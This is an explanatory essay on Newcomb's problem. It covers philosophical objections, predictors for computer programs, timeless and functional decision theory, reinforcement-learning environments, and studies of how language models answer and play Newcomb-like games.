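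Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects that Schmidt has captured only the impression of backward causation. Slezak thinks it is a mistake to look for a plausible mechanism, because the mysterious link between the choice and the contents is the whole point of the story. He calls Newcomb's problem a "pseudo-problem" with no right answer. He finds support in the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who eventually stopped regarding it as a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's staircase, which climbs continuously and ends where it began. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006), published in *Theory and Decision*, presents this "no box" view at greater length.

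Slezak compares the problem to the liar paradox, which arises from sentences like "This sentence is false." Suppose the demon reliably predicts what a person will do, and the person resolves to do the opposite of whatever the demon predicts. The person has then resolved to do the opposite of whatever they do, which is impossible.

The contradiction is real, but ordinary two-boxers don't make that resolution. They take both boxes whatever the forecast was, and a predictor can easily be right about them. Viger and colleagues describe the kind of player Slezak needs in a version of the game where people look inside the opaque box before choosing. A "defier" takes both boxes if the million is there and only the empty box if it isn't, so the predictor is always wrong. In the standard problem the box stays closed, so a would-be defier doesn't know which choice would falsify the forecast.

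Burgess also defends the legitimacy of the problem against Slezak and others. He argues that earlier analyses have generally relied on evidence conditional on taking one particular option, and that some of their implicit assumptions are subtly flawed. In his 2004 paper, Burgess said that a person can influence the common cause by committing to one-boxing. Slezak also complains that this is a futile attempt to separate the commitment from the choice and so outwit the predictor. Burgess's distinction between intending and doing is relevant here, because the toxin puzzle suggests that the two can be separated, at least in terms of a person's reasons, though this does not make it any easier to fool a predictor who can foresee both.

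Slezak also proposes a laboratory version of the problem. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. A computer could use this signal to fill or empty the box before the person consciously chooses. The proposal is in tension with his claim that there is no genuine choice to make, because an experimenter could run the game and pay the winners. CDT's recommendation in this version depends on when the decision happens. If the early brain activity is already part of the decision, the decision determines the box's contents and CDT recommends one box. If the decision is the later conscious event, the brain activity is a common cause of the decision and the contents, and CDT recommends both boxes.

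Newcomb's problem may not require a working predictor. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, points out that people face the problem as long as they believe that someone has predicted their choice. Someone who wrongly believed in Schmidt's dwarfs would still have to decide whether to leave the £1,000 behind.

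## What changes when the chooser is a computer program?

Nobody can yet predict people's choices as Nozick's Being does, but anyone with a computer can build a predictor for a program. The predictor copies the program, runs the copy on the same description of the game, and fills the opaque box according to the copy's output before the original runs. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that this makes Newcomb's problem easy to set up for software, and that successful software normally exists in many copies. Because we also know why the predictor is reliable, we don't have to infer its reliability from a track record.

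### Choosing a program and choosing an act

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so the copy's output perfectly predicts the program's choice. A program that returns "one box" earns $1,000,000, and one that returns "two boxes" earns $1,000.

Other programs use random numbers. Suppose a program returns "one box" with probability *r* (here a property of the program, not of the predictor), and the predictor relies on one independent run of a copy. This game drops Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone who leaves the choice to chance. The box is full with probability *r*, and the program collects the visible $1,000 with probability 1 − *r*, so it earns on average

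*r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000

If the program returns "one box" with probability *r* = 0.9, its average payoff is $900,100. The forecast and the choice come from separate runs, which both return "one box" 81 percent of the time and both return "two boxes" 1 percent of the time, so they agree 82 percent of the time. Each extra percentage point of *r* adds $9,990 to the average payoff, so the best program has *r* = 1.

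A programmer who follows CDT would also write that program, provided the predictor has not yet made its copy, because the code determines what goes into the box. Once the predictor has filled the box, however, an output of "two boxes" still adds $1,000. The program with *r* = 0.9 gets both the million and the $1,000 in 9 percent of its runs, while the program with *r* = 1 never gets both. The program with *r* = 1 is still the best one to write, even though the other output would have paid more on every run. These claims are consistent because the choice of program affects the box's contents and the choice of act does not.

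The source of the random numbers matters as well. If the copy and the original read the same stored list, their outputs always match. For a chooser who knows that *r* is 0.9, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Independent random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast and choice agree** | 82% | 100% |
| **Program's average earnings** | $900,100 | $900,100 |
| **EDT's advice on a single act** | Two boxes | One box |
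| **CDT's advice on a single act** | Two boxes | Two boxes |

The program's earnings are the same in both columns because they depend on how often each run returns "one box", not on whether the runs match. EDT's advice changes because, with independent numbers and a known *r*, the act gives no evidence of what the copy did.

If the chooser doesn't know *r*, and it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, returning "one box" is evidence that *r* is high and that the copy probably returned "one box" too. The conditional reliability is then 82 percent for both choices, and EDT favours one box by an expected $820,000 to $181,000. This holds even with independent random numbers, because the unknown *r* is a common cause of the forecast and the choice.

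### One computation, run twice

Nozick left one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which a gene causes both a habit and a disease. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses advance commitment to address this question. In his version of those cases, a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although chewing gum helps protect them. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't chew.

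Suppose people could make resolutions they could not break. Before the predictor made its forecast, a causal decision theorist would resolve to take one box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. The same person would have no reason to resolve against gum, since no resolution can change a gene. A two-boxer can accept this difference between the cases and reply, as Burgess did, that a reason to intend an act need not be a reason to perform it.

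Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends one box even without a resolution. It adds abstract computations, whose outputs may be unknown, to the diagrams that causal decision theorists use. Two calculators in different cities show the same answer to the same sum because both carry out the same computation, though neither affects the other. Timeless decision theory represents a decision as the output of such a computation. In the copied-program game, a single computation determines both what the copy returned before the predictor filled the box and what the original returns now. The program therefore earns more if that computation returns "one box". The gene in the gum case is not the output of anyone's decision, so the theory agrees with CDT in that case and recommends chewing.

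Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) later proposed a successor in *Functional Decision Theory*. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the chooser picks the output that would lead to the best outcome.

Shared code is an unusual common cause. In the earlier example, the predictor asked only about people's profession, so a philosopher who knew the rule learned nothing more about the forecast by choosing. Oesterheld notes that two copies of a program depend on each other even for someone who knows their shared source code. Such a person can know the code without knowing what it will return. He suggests that a causal diagram could represent this dependence with a "logical node", which stands for the algorithm's output and is a common cause of both copies' decisions.

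The difficulty is saying what would be true if the output were different. If a deterministic program returns "two boxes", supposing that the same computation returns "one box" is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. Under that supposition, an exact copy's output should clearly change too. It is much less clear what should change when the predictor uses a rough model of the chooser, because someone has to decide whether the model does the same computation. A predictor that asks only about people's profession presumably doesn't do the same computation, so timeless decision theory would recommend taking both boxes.

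### An automaton that may be the simulation

Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, an essay from a research programme on the foundations of physics, reaches one-boxing by a different argument. Its chooser is an automaton programmed to get as many puppies as possible. If the predictor expects it to open both boxes, each box contains one puppy. If the predictor expects it to open only box A, that box contains three puppies and box B contains one. When the prediction is correct, the automaton gets two puppies by opening both boxes and three by opening only A. But whatever the boxes contain, opening both would yield one more puppy than opening only A.

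According to the essay, the paradox arises because the usual description leaves out how the predictor knows the choice in advance. The predictor ran a perfect simulation of the automaton and filled the boxes according to the simulation's choice. The simulation and the automaton run the same algorithm on the same information, so neither can tell which it is. Each must allow that the boxes may still be empty, to be filled according to its own choice, so each opens only A.

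This argument works without EDT. Let *p* be the probability the automaton assigns to being the simulation, and suppose it values only the puppies that the real automaton will get. If it is the simulation, choosing A alone adds two puppies to A. If it is the real automaton, choosing A alone forgoes the puppy in B. CDT favours opening only A if 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above one third. With Newcomb's prizes the threshold falls to 1 in 1,001, so a small chance that the choice still affects the contents is enough, much as in Weber's version.

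The argument depends on the predictor's method. If a program consists of a single instruction to return "two boxes", the predictor can read the code instead of running a simulation, so the chooser has no reason to wonder whether it is a simulation. A simulation that valued only its own winnings would also have no motive to help the real automaton.

The essay adds that a perfect predictor is impossible if the automaton's choice depends on a suitable quantum measurement. Such an automaton resembles the program that uses independent random numbers. At *r* = 0.5, a copy's output would match the original's only half the time.

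### Programs that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. An ordinary environment calculates the next reward from what the agent has observed and done. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an "extended environment" that also takes the agent itself as an input. The environment can then run copies of the agent to find out what it would do in situations that never arise. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) had already studied a narrower class, in which the imagined situation differs from the real one only in the latest observation.

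Alexander and colleagues say that taking one box is clearly the optimal strategy for Newcomb's problem when it is put in these terms. That is correct for their question of how much a whole agent earns. Since π determines both the copy's act and the original's, no deterministic agent can be simulated as a one-boxer and then take both boxes. A two-boxer who is asking only about the act can accept this result.

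Their "Tempting Button" environment shows how a learner can miss the difference. On a quarter of turns there is a button, and the agent earns 1 point for pushing it and loses 1 for ignoring it. On the other turns the agent's action doesn't matter. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to see whether it would have pushed a button had there been one. The agent loses a point if the copy pushes and earns one if it doesn't. An agent that always pushes averages −0.5 points per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. Over 100,000 steps, four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24. They earned a point whenever they pushed a button, and had no direct way to discover that the same habit lost them points on the other turns.

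Oesterheld asks which decision theory a program follows if its goal is a high score from an overseer. Two theories are involved: the one the program uses to maximize its score, and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. Oesterheld proves that the overseer's evidence determines which of them prevails:

| What the overseer sees | Theory that determines the choice |
|---|---|
| The money won | The program's |
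| Only the act | The overseer's |

Suppose the predictor is 90 percent reliable and the overseer sees only the act. An overseer who uses EDT gives one-boxing the higher score, so a program that follows CDT will take one box, because its act causes its score. If the overseer uses CDT, two-boxing scores higher, and even a program that follows EDT takes both boxes. An overseer who sees the winnings bases the score on the money, so the program faces Newcomb's original problem.

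Designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should therefore have the overseer assign scores before it observes the results. The proof covers single decisions by a program that already follows one of the two theories. Oesterheld left open which theory, if any, describes programs that learn.

### What language models answer and what they choose

Language models are programs that often choose their words partly at random, so a model has something like the *r* in the example. Researchers have mostly asked models about Newcomb's problem instead of making them play it. The largest set of questions is DTBench, which Oesterheld and co-authors introduced in 2024. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning about predictors and near copies, and another 130 that ask about a model's attitudes.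 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent of the reasoning questions right. Random guessing would score 40 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the results. A high score shows that a model can work out the consequences of such situations, but not which theory it would follow, because a convinced two-boxer could also get every question right.

Models have usually favoured one box when asked directly. All seven leading models did so in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026 that included Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same answer in the earlier *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*. A commenter on the forum version of that post suspected the models were partly repeating LessWrong, because some called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong users do.

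The attitude questions can mislead too. One example in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends. The model answered no all four times. That counts as the "CDT" answer, but a model could answer no without agreeing with CDT.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that the other player was similar to it by some percentage, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each setting. Cooperating with a near copy is comparable to one-boxing, since the act is evidence of what the other player does but doesn't cause it.

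When similarity was not mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten games at 80 percent similarity, but in none at 100 percent. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level, even though its answers favored one box.

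The models' written reasoning often included the idea that a similar player would make the same choice, and it mostly aimed to raise the model's own payoff. But three of the models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, which is hard to explain as a careful application of EDT. Playing these games is closer to actual behaviour than answering a question about Newcomb's problem, but the payoffs still existed only as text in a prompt.

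Training on choices can also change a model's stated views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes training Kimi K2.6 in games against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

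If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages −0.07 points and a defector 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though a model that always cooperated with its copies would earn 1 point per game and one that always defected would earn 0. The scoring method compares single acts while holding the other answers fixed, as CDT does.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers think it very unlikely that companies would train their models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

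The new opinion also depended on how the question was worded. Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 trials after training, up from none of 20 before, when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. But it never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game.
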